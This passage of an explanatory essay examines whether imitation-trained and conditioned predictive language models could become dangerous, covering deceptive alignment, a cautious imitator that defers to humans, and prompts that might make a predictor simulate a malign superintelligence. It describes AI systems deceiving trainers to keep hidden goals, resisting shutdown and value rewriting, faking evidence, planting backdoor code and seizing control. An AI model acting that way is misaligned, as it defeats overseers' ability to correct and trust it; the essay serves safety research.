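The AI researcher David Krueger raised a worry of this kind in 2019. As Cohen and Hutter restate it, the instruction "achieve X" is often simpler than "achieve X the way a human would". For example, "cure the patient" is much shorter than a full account of a doctor's training, habits and blind spots. A learner biased towards simple explanations may therefore model some human actions as the optimal way to achieve X. In a similar situation later, it would do whatever is optimal rather than what a human would do. According to the argument, the optimal way to achieve almost anything is to take control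 of humanity first, so that all available resources can go towards it.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a predictor has to explain all of its data. Most human actions are plainly not optimal, so a learner that described people as perfect planners in a few special contexts would still have to describe them as ordinary people everywhere else. This is more complicated than describing them as ordinary people throughout. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that anyone could assemble a data set of purely optimal actions, since humans can't reliably recognise them.

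Data can quickly outweigh simplicity, and language models train on trillions of words. As a rough example, suppose the perfect planner takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the human. A learner that halves its starting confidence for every extra bit then initially favours the perfect planner by 2^1000 to 1. Suppose also that each action in the data is twice as probable under the human description. Each action halves those odds, so the two descriptions are equally probable after 1,000 actions, and after 1,100 the learner favours the human one by 2^100 to 1.

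Krueger's argument also depends on two incompatible ideas of competence. It is plausible that the data look optimal only if competence means careful, sensible work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, but the frightening conclusion follows only if competence means conquering the world to be sure of success. Cohen and Hutter point out that no human has ever done anything optimally in that second sense, so no human action would look like an example of it.

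Cohen and Hutter argue that training selects a description for how well it predicts, regardless of how well similar descriptions do. If a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it. This is their response to the objection that real networks are messy and might learn the wrong description when two are very similar.

A mild version of Krueger's point seems to be true. When human behaviour is close to some simple rule, a network may learn the rule and leave out the human mistakes. Davis's dialogue mentions a small network that trained on 80% of the addition problems in a clock arithmetic with 59 hours. It found a general method and got the other 20% right. Likewise, a learner trained on people's sums might add correctly where a tired person would slip. This is harmless, because adding correctly doesn't require power over anyone. The risky tasks are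 open-ended ones such as running a company. In these tasks, people act so differently from a ruthless perfect planner that the data are strong evidence against the planner as a model of human behaviour.

The reply therefore works for situations that resemble the training data. It is less secure for situations that no human has been in. There, every description that fits the past data remains possible, and the learner's choice among them depends on which are simple for its network to represent. Users can also make a learner imitate humans less closely after training. The chess models outplayed the players they learned from when software always chose the most likely move, and a learner used this way no longer acts quite as any human would.

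### Goals that form inside the learner

Yudkowsky gave an earlier argument, in 2008, that doesn't depend on what the learner is predicting. Predicting very well sometimes requires deciding what to think about next, and whatever part of the learner makes those decisions must be aiming at an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity, so that part will notice this and seek control.

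Cohen and Hutter reply that making one accurate prediction is a short-term goal, and that the attention director has no reason to believe its choices can affect the outside world. In all its experience, its choices have only changed a computation that ends when the prediction is finished, so the simplest model of their effects covers only that computation. The director may know a great deal about Earth, including that it has computers, because it needs this knowledge to predict people. But to choose between actions, it must have a view about what would happen if it acted differently, and knowledge of what actually happens on Earth doesn't supply that. It would have to assume, with no observation to support it, some way for its choices to reach the world. A computation could in principle affect its surroundings by making the hardware misbehave, but computers are built to prevent this, and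 the director would have no motive to try it a first time.

This is a good reply. Like the case for myopic predictors, it depends on training that never rewards effects on the world, so it would be weaker for a system whose training rewarded them.

Doomimir illustrates the worry with an alien whom people have captured and forced to act in a play. She learns her lines and plays an obedient character, but her performance is no evidence of what she will do after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had goals before anyone gave her a script, whereas a neural network starts with none and gets everything from training. This leaves the question of whether training a network to imitate could give it goals separate from those of the characters it plays.

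The deceptive alignment argument describes one way that training a network to imitate humans might produce a dangerous agent. Cohen and Hutter adapt the argument from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and others, whose examples are about reinforcement learning. Suppose that training produces a planner with its own goal inside the network. The planner believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that training alters the network whenever it predicts badly, and that people will later put the network to use. It therefore predicts humans accurately during training to preserve its goal, and waits for a chance to take control.

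Cohen and Hutter say that the planner's beliefs don't follow from anything it needs to know. To help predict the next action, it doesn't need to think of itself as existing after the next adjustment to the network. This seems only partly convincing, because plenty of ordinary text explains how companies train language models and then release them, and a model that predicts such text well will learn those facts. Part of the model might not apply those facts to itself, though, and Cohen and Hutter are right that nobody has shown it must.

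They also reply that a deceptive network must contain some part that predicts what a human would do, and that the planner's only contribution during training is to approve that part's answer every time. Approving every answer takes no intelligence, so training would tend to replace the planner with a fixed "yes" and use the freed capacity for better prediction. If the planner and the human-predicting part share the same connections, the planner should still decay, just as a network trained on pictures and sounds gradually loses its skill with sounds once it is trained only on pictures.

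Cohen and Hutter admit that this argument is not conclusive and that it depends on how the network is built. A useless part decays only if adjusting it improves the predictions or if training favours simpler networks. So the reply makes a deceptive imitator seem unlikely but doesn't rule one out, and answering the question requires looking inside actual networks.

### An imitator that asks for help

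None of these replies is a proof, but an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), proves results for a different design, in which the learner hands the decision back to the human when it is unsure. The paper starts from the problem that one mistake can lead a learner into situations where it has no data, and so to more mistakes. In earlier work reviewed there, a learner with an error rate of ε in the demonstrator's own situations is guaranteed to make at most T²ε errors over T steps. With one error per thousand actions and a hundred steps, that limit is ten errors. Earlier proofs also assumed that the task restarts, like a driving lesson in which the pupil gets a new car after every crash. Many real tasks never restart; a salesman who has offended a client, for example, can't begin the relationship again.

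Their learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, which may be infinitely long, and gives each a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that gave the action a high probability gain weight. It then ranks the models from heaviest to lightest and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designer chooses. With α = 0.01 and weights of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.008, the first two models stay and the third drops out, because 0.008 is less than 0.01 × 0.998.

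For each action, the learner uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the leftover probability the learner asks the demonstrator to choose. Suppose two models of a doctor remain, and there are three possible replies to a patient:

| Reply | Model A | Model B | Learner acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come in on Thursday | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
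| Take these tablets | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No treatment needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ask the doctor | | | 0.2 |

If the models agreed completely, the learner would never ask. If one model gave the tablets a probability of zero, the learner would never prescribe them without asking.

As long as the true model of the doctor is among those that remain, the learner can't choose any reply on its own more often than the doctor would. Asking the doctor can make a reply slightly more likely, because the doctor may choose it too. If the learner asks with probability θ, the total probability of any reply is therefore at most (1 + θ) times what it would be with the doctor alone. This factor can compound over many replies. With θ fixed at 0.1, it could be as large as 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, after a hundred replies. The proof therefore has to show that the learner asks less and less often.

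Cohen and colleagues prove that the learner asks ever more rarely, though it may never stop asking. Let θ be the probability that it asks at a given step, w the prior weight of the true model, and |A| the number of possible actions. The expected sum of θ³ over all future steps is then at most s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12). They also show that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true model always remains among those the learner considers, so α should be well below w.

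The main safety result concerns any bad event that would have had a probability p over t steps if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The probability that the event happens under the learner, with the true model never having dropped out, is at most

t²s / (L − 3 log log(1 + e^(L/3)))³, where L = log(t²s/(27p)).

This limit shrinks towards zero as p does. If p is small enough, the learner is therefore unlikely to cause disasters that the human would almost never cause. Unlike earlier guarantees, the result holds without an upper bound on how bad the event might be.

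But the limit falls extremely slowly as p falls. Even in an easy case with two possible actions, w = 0.5, α = 0.05 and a hundred steps, the limit is above 1, and so uninformative, until p is below about 10^(−923). No one could establish that a human's chance of causing a disaster is that low. The theorem is important because it shows that such a guarantee exists in a world that never restarts, but a designer couldn't use its numbers to certify a real system.

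The method can do much better than the formula. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agency employee who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each client, each of four restaurant features (such as a Michelin star) appears with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3^12, or about half a million, possible models of the employee. A client quits after seeing strong evidence that the choices follow the wrong pattern. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients wanted a restaurant in three out of eight steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of their requests. With the simulation's α of 10^(−14) and equal prior weights, the formula would have allowed s to be about 2 × 10^50.

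The proofs rest on strong assumptions. The list must include the true model of the demonstrator, which Cohen and colleagues concede is often unrealistic, since a computer model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They hope that a close approximation would be enough, but they haven't proved it. The demonstrator must also be available to answer, and the designer must choose α well, which means estimating w without knowing the true model. The safety result also assumes that an action has the same effects whether the human or the learner chose it, so it fails if clients treat a letter differently once they learn that a machine wrote it.

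An ordinary language model has no such procedure. It samples a token even when the text so far could have come from either an honest doctor or a quack, whereas the cautious learner would pass the disputed cases to the doctor.

### People with more power than people have

Even a perfect guarantee would only ensure that the learner behaves like its demonstrator. If the demonstrator cheats one client in ten, a faithful learner may do the same. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that some people want humanity to die out, or at least want a great many people to die, and that an imitator of such people could be an extinction risk. Cohen and Hutter only say that very few humans would accept extinction. A small share can matter if there are many imitators. If one simulated person in 10,000 would do something terrible given enough power, the chance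 that at least one of 100,000 independent simulations would do so is above 99.99%.

Developers can choose a decent person for the model to imitate, which helps a good deal. But even decent people have motives that we might not want in a machine. They generally don't want to die and would resist brainwashing. A faithful imitation of a kind doctor might well object if told that engineers were about to switch it off and rewrite its values, since the real doctor would.

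The risk also depends on how many imitations run and how fast they work. Simplicia suggests that an army of cheap, very clever actresses who stay in character could do a great deal of good. Doomimir answers that anyone who relies on such an army has already handed over control. If a thousand copies of one person each worked a hundred times as fast as the original, they would do 100,000 years of work in a year. No single human has ever taken over the world, but none has been able to work on that scale. Large organisations are a closer comparison, and some have conquered countries. They had to hold together people with different interests, any of whom might refuse an order or talk to a journalist, whereas copies of one person might disagree much less.

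Grilo expects the opposite effect, because there would be many imitators and power would spread among them as new inventions have usually spread through the economy, so no single imitator could suddenly dominate the rest. This is reasonable if different people own the imitators and the imitators copy different humans. It is less reassuring if one company runs a million copies of the same imitator. Copies would also catch fewer of each other's mistakes, since they are likely to share the same blind spots. And because no human has ever been one of a thousand copies, a learner has no examples of human behaviour in that position and has to guess how its demonstrator would act.

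The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses how much the safety of trained AI systems in general, not only imitations of humans, depends on their having human-like motives. By this he means motives built from human concepts, so even an AI that wanted only paperclips would qualify if it meant by "paperclip" what we mean. He accepts that an AI with a slightly wrong idea of the best long-term future could cause a catastrophe by pursuing it as hard as possible. But he thinks an AI that only has to follow instructions and turn down chances to seize power can tolerate more error. He imagines one that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some strange cases. This AI is a threat only if, in some of those cases, a lie would bring it dangerous power. He compares this to recognising cats in photographs, which a program can do reliably with a slightly odd concept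 of a cat, even if it would do badly at drawing the most cat-like image possible.

On this view, an imitator doesn't have to copy its human perfectly, as long as its errors don't appear when it could seize power. Carlsmith still thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on the restraint of machines that are smarter than people and have strange motives. But he also points out that if the classic argument for AI takeover is right, even perfect human ideals wouldn't prevent a takeover, because an AI with long-term aims and enough routes to power would find one that its principles allowed.

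He divides the decision to seize power into how much an agent wants power, how content it is without it, how strongly it objects to the means, and how much it wants to avoid the consequences of failing. An accurate imitation of a decent person would keep that person's objections to lying and violence. But fear of failure depends on the chance of success, and a thousand fast copies of the imitation would have a better chance than any human has ever had.

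## Asking for work beyond what humans would produce

An imitation of a decent researcher is fairly safe, but it mostly produces what that researcher could have produced. People will want more from a powerful predictor. They could give it the title page of a paper nobody has written and have it predict the rest. Hubinger and colleagues' main example is a paper that fully solves AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Because nobody has solved it, the predictor has to infer how such a paper could have come to exist, and the most likely explanation may be that a hostile AI wrote it.

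The predictor doesn't need any goals of its own for this to happen. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger puts the chance that training on text alone leads to a catastrophically misaligned model at 1 to 5%. His estimate two years earlier was 5 to 10%, and he lowered it because much larger models have remained predictors. The lower estimate is reassuring about hidden goals, but a predictor without them could still infer that the text it is predicting has a dishonest author.

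### From a document back to its cause

Hubinger and colleagues compare a language model to a system that predicts what a security camera will show. Suppose the camera watches a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the picture may look the same as if the diamond were still there. To predict the camera's pictures over a long period, the system has to estimate hidden states, which are things the camera doesn't show, such as whether a thief is in the building.

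A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. The model infers the hidden states that probably led to a passage, then predicts what else those states would lead to. For example, it infers who is writing a letter from the opening. Hubinger and colleagues expect it to represent a writer's immediate surroundings fairly closely and distant events only roughly.

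The best explanation for a passage depends on what other information the model has. Hubinger gives the example of a model that is told he has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. If it has little other information about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. If it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, that explanation is ruled out, and it might infer an earthquake instead. More information can therefore lead a model to a stranger explanation. Likewise, the more information a model has about the state of alignment research, the harder it is to explain a sudden solution as ordinary progress.

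### Why an ambitious title isn't enough

The researchers tried the request on GPT-3.5, a now long-outdated OpenAI model. Given only the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it generated text stating that there is no single solution and discussing what solving the problem would involve. A real article with that title would probably have done the same. When the researchers presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model generated an announcement of a full solution, but the passage only described what the report would contain.

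An ambitious title is weak evidence that a text contains a solution. A post called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could well be an April Fools' joke. To make a joke less likely, Hubinger and colleagues suggest giving the model more observations, such as technical reviews, news reports and cryptographically signed statements from researchers who have checked the work. But together these observations describe an event that human researchers are very unlikely to bring about soon. A user who wants a real solution can't avoid this, because the model will usually produce an ordinary article if ordinary events could easily explain the observations.

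In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a chess program. As AI systems improve, asking a predictor for better work makes it increasingly likely to predict what an AI would produce.

In the worst case, the author of the alignment paper is a malign superintelligence that wants to manipulate its readers. It could publish something that looks like a solution, expecting people elsewhere to one day have a predictor show it to them. If they followed its instructions, they might build an AI that shared the superintelligence's goals. The predictor doesn't need to have seen text by such an AI. It only has to give some probability to one existing, and a very improbable document can raise that probability a great deal. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that models will predict malign superintelligences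 before any exist. But the size of the danger depends on how much probability the models give them, which could be negligible.

### How improbable is too improbable?

Bayes' rule compares how often each possible cause would lead to what we observe. Let m be the model's prior probability that a malign superintelligence exists, s the probability that such an AI would produce the document, and h the probability that humans would produce it if there were no such AI. Leaving out other explanations, the probability that the author is malign is

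ms / (ms + (1 − m)h).

Suppose m is 1%, s is 100% and h is 0.1%. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, 1,000 contain the AI, and the document appears in all of them. Of the other 99,000, only 99 contain the document. The AI is therefore the author in 1,000 of the 1,099 worlds where the document exists, or 91%.

If humans had a 10% chance of writing the paper, they would do so in 9,900 worlds, and the AI's share would fall to about 9%. It would fall by the same amount if the human chance stayed at 0.1% but the AI had only a 1% chance of producing the paper. For a given prior, only the ratio of s to h matters. Here are some other combinations, all with a prior of 1%:

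| Chance that humans would write it | Malign author, if the AI certainly would | Malign author, if the AI has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

Let m be the prior probability that a malign AI is the author, and let h and s be the probabilities that a human and the malign AI, respectively, would produce the document. The malign AI is the more likely author when h is below s × m/(1 − m). If m is 1% and the AI would certainly produce the document, this threshold is just over 1%, almost the same as the prior. Hubinger and colleagues therefore argue that users who ask for something less probable than a malign superintelligence already existing should expect the predictor to simulate that superintelligence.

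Even a 9% chance of a malign author would be far too high for most purposes, so the floor doesn't cleanly separate safe requests from dangerous ones. The same assumption, that the AI would satisfy any condition with certainty, also means that no condition can bring the risk below the prior of 1%. Even a news report that AI research had stopped would not help, because a sufficiently capable AI could have faked it.

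These probabilities are the model's, not the user's. A user may think a solution has a 10% chance of appearing next year, while the model, which has more information about the field, gives it 0.1%. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the model for its probabilities first, though this is harder for imaginary versions of the present than for future events. They also warn that the prior could be quite high by the time anyone has such a powerful predictor. Uncertainty about what rival companies have built might alone raise it.

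Splitting a request into steps can increase the risk of a malign author. Suppose a user wants three results, each with a 10% chance of appearing naturally, and pastes each one into the prompt for the next. If the three are independent, their combined chances fall from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, so the risk rises from 9% to 50% to 91%. A discussion of *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions* (2022) raises the same difficulty of placing future research in the past without making a malicious AI its most likely source.

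Three separate requests would each keep the risk at 9%, but the chance of at least one malign answer would still be about 25%. This assumes that the model assigns a probability to the AI's existence and in effect samples again for each request. If the model's predictions already fix whether the AI exists and only the user is unsure, every answer comes from the same kind of author and further requests add no risk.

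### Could an AI arrange the evidence, and would it bother?

The 91% figure depends on the AI being certain to produce the document. James Lucassen, whom Hubinger mentored, states this assumption explicitly in *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* (2022). He assumes that a manipulative AI knows people elsewhere are running simulations, anticipates what they will ask for, and has a probability of about 1 of arranging events to match.

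Lucassen imagines an AI that has secretly taken over its world and then spends a thousand years getting humans to produce fake alignment research. It does this because it might be in a simulation, or because it wants influence in worlds where it doesn't exist. If people in one of those worlds simulate this one, they will copy its code, believing humans wrote it. The AI gives up very little by spending a thousand years this way, compared with what it might gain.

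This is possible, but the AI would have to care about worlds it will never see, guess that people there are using predictors, and think the effort worthwhile. An AI that only wanted humans' resources might be just as hostile to them without meeting these conditions. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many malign AIs might not care about fooling anyone, but say the danger exists as long as some do. That is true, but the size of the danger depends on how many do. If only one in a hundred would produce the document, the risk in our example falls from 91% to 9%.

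Perfect foresight is an even stronger assumption than hostility. Suppose the user's imaginary paper has a random ten-digit serial number on its title page. That exact paper is ten billion times less probable than the same paper with any serial number, whether a human or an AI wrote it. Unless the AI could foresee the number, s and h both fall by the same factor and the risk doesn't change. So improbability makes a document suspicious only if a malign AI would be much more likely than humans to produce the improbable part. The simple floor ignores this difference because it assumes the AI can anticipate everything. Hubinger and colleagues concede that this assumption is "clearly not fully true" and say that any failure of it makes conditioning safer.

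The chance that humans would produce such work, h, may also be higher than it looks. A predictor can explain an alignment paper by inferring a world in which the field started earlier or attracted more talented people, without assuming a sudden breakthrough by today's researchers. All these possibilities count towards h, and Hubinger and colleagues say the possibilities may limit how improbable such a condition can become.

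A model could also infer that the document is fiction, or that someone made it up as a prompt. It might then continue with what the user would have typed next, which is useless but not especially dangerous. The researchers found some signs of this in GPT-3.5, which often judged news articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic, even when it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But its judgments were inconsistent. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. It didn't seem to weigh the evidence carefully, so calculations with Bayes' rule probably describe an ideal predictor much better than GPT-3.5.

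Newer models may be better at noticing artificial text. Hubinger reported in 2025 that there were already signs that models were getting better at recognizing tests. A model that could also recognize made-up documents would need a very convincing prompt before it treated the alignment paper as real. This would make it harder to get useful work from the model this way, but also harder to accidentally make it simulate a malign superintelligence.

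### An AI author need not be malign

Hubinger and colleagues give one anecdote of a model attributing its own text to an AI. They gave a version of GPT-3.5 the heading "The future of AI", and it wrote a bland essay on lost jobs and possible misuse, then added, "This article was written by an AI writer." When they asked for the author at the start of the article, it wrote "Sophia". They suggest that the model may have predicted an AI author because the essay resembled AI writing, or because a credit at the end of an article may be more common when the author is an AI.

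This evidence was always weak. Developers had trained the model further to follow instructions, which may have made it more inclined to call itself an AI. The researchers reproduced the result on the same day but got different text when they tried later. In 2023 they listed as open questions how well models can tell AI writing from human writing, and whether models are more likely to attribute expert work to an AI than amateur work. Hubinger describes models getting better at noticing tests, which is a related ability, but a model could recognise a test without being able to tell who wrote an essay.

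A predictor can infer that an AI wrote something without inferring that the AI is malign. Suppose the training data describe AI systems that prove new theorems and mathematicians who confirm that the proofs are correct. The beginning of an exceptionally good proof would then give the predictor good evidence that an AI wrote it, but little evidence that the AI was malign. Hubinger himself thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, although he is still very worried about future ones.

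We can add benign AIs to the earlier calculation. Suppose that in 10% of worlds there is a benign AI that could solve alignment, and that in a tenth of those it has done so. Out of 100,000 worlds, the benign AI then produces the paper in 1,000, the malign AI produces it in another 1,000, and humans produce it in 89 of the remaining 89,000. The chance that an AI wrote the paper is 96%, but the chance that a malign AI wrote it falls from 91% to 48%.

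How much this helps depends on the subject. A good record in mathematics might give the predictor little evidence about who would publish a complete alignment solution. Readers can also check a proof step by step, but they can't easily check whether a new way of building AI will stay safe once the AI is much more capable than they are. Hubinger and colleagues considered accepting only proofs that a computer can check, so that it wouldn't matter who wrote them. They thought this was unlikely to work, because most useful work can't be written as such proofs and the checking process could have weaknesses, especially if people also read the output.

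### What a weak model's guess can contain

A predictor that isn't superintelligent can still infer a superintelligent author and write its best guess at what that author would say. It only needs to understand, as people already do, that such an AI could exist and might try to do harm. Hubinger and colleagues think the guess would be as untrustworthy as a person doing their best to act like a malign superintelligence, and that hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival.

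But the imitation can only contain ideas the predictor can find. Suppose only a superintelligence could think of an argument that would persuade careful engineers to release a dangerous AI. A human-level predictor could predict that its character would look for such an argument, but it couldn't write one, just as a weak chess player asked to imitate a champion can't reproduce the champion's moves. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that even a really dumb model can try to act as a superintelligence but will be very bad at it.

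If the model predicts a paper of only human quality, the paper could still do as much damage as one from a dishonest human expert. It might have a well-hidden gap in its proof, or come with code that gives an outsider control of the system. It might recommend a line of research that sounds reasonable but wastes years. People know something about dealing with dishonest experts, so they could have others review the work and refuse to run code that nobody understands. These precautions would work less well if the model wrote papers faster than anyone could check them, or if readers trusted the paper because they thought they had asked for honest research.

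The claim that a weak model's guess is dangerous seems right, but it doesn't justify assuming that one look at a malign answer is always fatal. Hubinger and colleagues assume this for most of their analysis, and Lucassen assumes that anyone who simulates a manipulative world loses immediately. Such an assumption may be a sensible precaution with a predictor strong enough to work out exactly how to manipulate its readers. With a human-level predictor, a malign answer is more like a report from a brilliant but hostile colleague, which can do serious harm only if someone acts on it and the usual checks fail.

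If a model can't solve alignment, asking it for a full solution can't produce one, however honest the simulated author is, and only makes a deceptive answer more likely. Hubinger and colleagues therefore recommend asking for no more than the model can do. A developer could list conditions from the most ordinary to the most improbable, measure how the quality of the model's work changes, and stop when the quality no longer improves.

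Models may not stay bad at this imitation. Hubinger says behaviour such as blackmail in current models is exaggerated and easy to spot, and he thinks it clearly comes from sources close to fiction about AI. As models become more capable, he expects more characters that reflect the model's own estimate of how a real superintelligence would behave, and some of these could be much better at hiding their aims. Readers may find it hard to tell when a predictor has reached this stage, because a successful deception would look like good research.

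### Safe only if we were already going to be safe

The discussion so far has assumed that the malign AI exists from the start, but one could also appear in the future that the model is predicting. If a user asks for an alignment paper from next year, there is little time for humans to solve alignment or for a malign AI to appear, and both become more likely if the user asks for a paper from thirty years ahead.

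In two imaginary worlds with made-up numbers, the chance that humans solve alignment without interference is 0.1% after one year, 5% after ten years and 20% after thirty. The worlds differ only in how likely a malign superintelligence is by each date. The calculation again assumes that such an AI would certainly produce the document.

| Date of the paper | Malign AI exists, dangerous world | Malign author, dangerous world | Malign AI exists, safer world | Malign author, safer world |
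|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 1 year | 1% | 91% | 0.01% | 9% |
| In 10 years | 20% | 83% | 0.2% | 4% |
| In 30 years | 50% | 83% | 0.5% | 2% |

In the dangerous world, a later date hardly helps, because the growing chance of a malign AI offsets the growing chance of human success. An accurate prediction of a future with misaligned AIs will contain their work. In the safer world, a later date makes the request reasonably safe, but people there need the answer much less, because they would probably have been fine without it. Hubinger and colleagues therefore say that this kind of conditioning is only safe if we were already going to be safe. Used this way, the predictor doesn't reduce the overall risk from AI.

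The argument is about requests that don't distinguish human authors from AI ones. It also treats a success in the simulation as worth no more than a success in reality. Lucassen points out that simulated researchers only have to write the solution down. Even if they discovered it a week before a hostile AI destroyed their world, we could still benefit by copying it, as long as the AI hadn't tampered with it.

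Lucassen compares simulating a plan's success with carrying out the plan in reality. Let n be the probability that a simulated world contains no manipulative AI before the user adds any conditions, and c the probability that a plan succeeds in a world without one. Simulating success gives an honest solution with probability nc/(nc + 1 − n), while carrying out the plan in reality succeeds with probability c. If n is 99% and c is 0.1%, simulation gives an honest solution about 9% of the time. This is the same example in which the author was malign 91% of the time, but simulation is still about ninety times more likely to succeed than trying the plan in reality.

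The case for taking this risk depends on how bad the alternatives are. Lucassen assumes that a malign simulation means certain defeat and that a failed plan does as well. Under these assumptions, simulation beats carrying out the plan when n is greater than 1/(2 − c), or about 50% if the plan is unlikely to work. If people could abandon a failed plan and try something else, the 91% chance of disaster would be far too high to accept.

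Lucassen also gives a rule for when a condition is too improbable to be worth using. It is never worth using if its natural probability is less than the odds that a manipulative AI exists multiplied by the odds of success by the best other method. With a 1% prior for the AI, the first odds are 1 to 99. If the other method has a 50% chance of success, its odds are 1 to 1, so the limit is about 1%. The limit rises to about 9% if the other method has a 90% chance, and falls to about 0.1% if it has a 10% chance. He says that going anywhere near these limits would require extraordinary confidence in the forecasts.

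Prompting cannot safely produce work that no conceivable group of humans could do, because the model would have to predict the output of an AI. Hubinger and colleagues accept this limit and hope instead to get work that a very capable group of people could do over several years under ideal conditions. For such work, a user may be able to keep the model predicting human work, for instance by describing a world in which nobody has built advanced AI.

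## Simulating human researchers in a world without advanced AI

If asking for superhuman work leads a predictor to simulate an AI, the user could instead ask for a large amount of human work. A predictor could in principle simulate a hundred researchers working for thirty years, who would achieve far more than one researcher working for a week. But the user has to describe a world in which these researchers can finish before anyone builds a dangerous AI, and the description mustn't be so strange that a hidden AI becomes the best explanation for it.

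### A textbook from the year 4000

The proposal grew out of a question from Hubinger, who asked whether changing a predictor's prompt could reveal if a simulated character is deceptive. The character, Alice, introduces herself as the world's best alignment researcher and gives helpful answers. In *Conditioning Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) pointed out that Alice might be an honest and able researcher, a hostile AI pretending to be one, or an overconfident human who happened to do well on the tests. A record of difficult proofs makes the overconfident human less likely. To detect a hostile AI, Jermyn suggested describing a world where it could easily take power, for example because a desperate country has promised its army to any superhuman AI, and checking whether Alice accepts the offer. But an AI that only steered people very gently, over a very long time, would pass this test.

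Jermyn's other idea, Patient Research, is meant to keep AI out of the simulated world. The prompt describes a history in which humanity bans research on more capable machine learning in the year 2000. Governments control every chip with more than 10,000 transistors, and the world spends 2% of its income on alignment. These arrangements last until the year 4000, when researchers finish a textbook on how to build safe superhuman AI. Over the next century, other people check it by machine and by reading it. The prompt stops at the start of the textbook, which the predictor then writes.

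Jozdien explained the appeal of such requests in *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (2022). A predictor favours likely outcomes over ones that best serve some goal, so if a user asks for a lot of paperclips, it describes someone buying them from a shop. Jozdien hoped that a very strong predictor could simulate a superhuman alignment researcher, but such a request may well lead it to simulate an AI instead. Hubinger and colleagues later settled on simulating humans doing difficult work in a world without AIs.

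Writing "2,000 years later" in a prompt doesn't give the predictor 2,000 years' worth of thinking. If it goes straight to the first page of the textbook, it has very little computation to work out what all those researchers discovered, and its guess may be hardly better than if the prompt had said "next year". To do better, it would have to write out much of the work in between, including the notes, failed attempts and reviews. Jermyn expects some savings because a clever model can take shortcuts, so simulating twice as much history may take less than twice the computation. But shortcuts only help when the model can predict a result without doing the work, which it usually can't in original research.

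The history also has to be believable. If a ban has a 1 in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years. If the yearly chance of collapse is 1 in 100, the probability falls to about 2 in a billion, and a malign AI that faked the whole history could easily be a better explanation. One commenter on Jermyn's post expected the predictor to conclude that an AI had taken over and was staging strange events so that we would simulate it and copy it into our world. Jermyn asked why this should be more likely than humans happening to do something odd. For example, he thought a world that outlawed simulations might have a powerful religion that distrusts computers. The commenter still preferred to simulate only worlds that are reasonably probable given the present one, which seems wise given how improbable a long-lasting ban can be.

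### Delaying AI in the simulated world

Jermyn's follow-up, *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, considers a predictor that can continue history from the present but can't reliably simulate a changed past. If a prompt describes a past without the industrial revolution, the model might still produce a history in which someone builds aeroplanes, because the training data mention them so often. It would then be sampling from a narrow and peculiar set of histories, with unpredictable results. Jermyn therefore only allows conditions about events after the training data end.

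One such condition is that the United States bans the export of its designs for AI chips. Factories abroad make most of these chips, so a ban would delay production by a few years while new American factories were built. It would fit past American trade policy, so it wouldn't look very suspicious. With those extra years, a user could add a less likely change, such as the spread of a religion that finds dignity only in human work. The chip shortage has to come first because a sudden worldwide change in values looks like manipulation if a powerful AI might already exist, and the shortage makes it less likely that one does.

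Hubinger and colleagues suggest harsher delays, such as a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a catastrophic solar flare, or a nuclear war that enough safety researchers survive to continue their work. The predictor has to give these events a reasonable probability, and its estimate may be much lower than the user's. These delays also harm the research, because alignment researchers test their ideas on large AI systems and would be limited to theory if a nuclear war left them without chip factories.

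Every detail added to a condition makes it less probable. For example, a war that stops chip production is more likely than one between two named countries in a named year. Jermyn suggested always using the least specific condition that achieves the goal. Lucassen thought this was right but wanted a more rigorous proof, since more complicated cases might have exceptions.

Even a world with only harmless AIs can cause trouble. Simulated researchers would probably want to use predictors of their own, and the original model would then have to predict the output of a predictor like itself about a world that contains that predictor. Some predictions come true because people act on them. If a model predicts that a share price will fall, people may sell and cause the fall. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a predictor that took such effects into account might choose predictions that steer the world,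 so they would prefer simulated worlds with no powerful AI of any kind. But if people know how to build useful predictors, someone will probably use one, and if nobody does, a hidden AI may be the reason.

As a backup, a user could also say that everyone in the simulated world agrees on the safest known way to build AI. Any AI that appears despite the other conditions is then more likely to be benign. But the user would have to know which methods are safe, and Hubinger and colleagues don't think anyone has a really good idea of how to align powerful AI agents.

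### Models that learned only from old text

Another way to keep AI out of a simulation is to train the predictor on text from before powerful AI seemed possible. The user then has to worry about whether a malign superintelligence already existed at that time, which is much less likely than one existing today.

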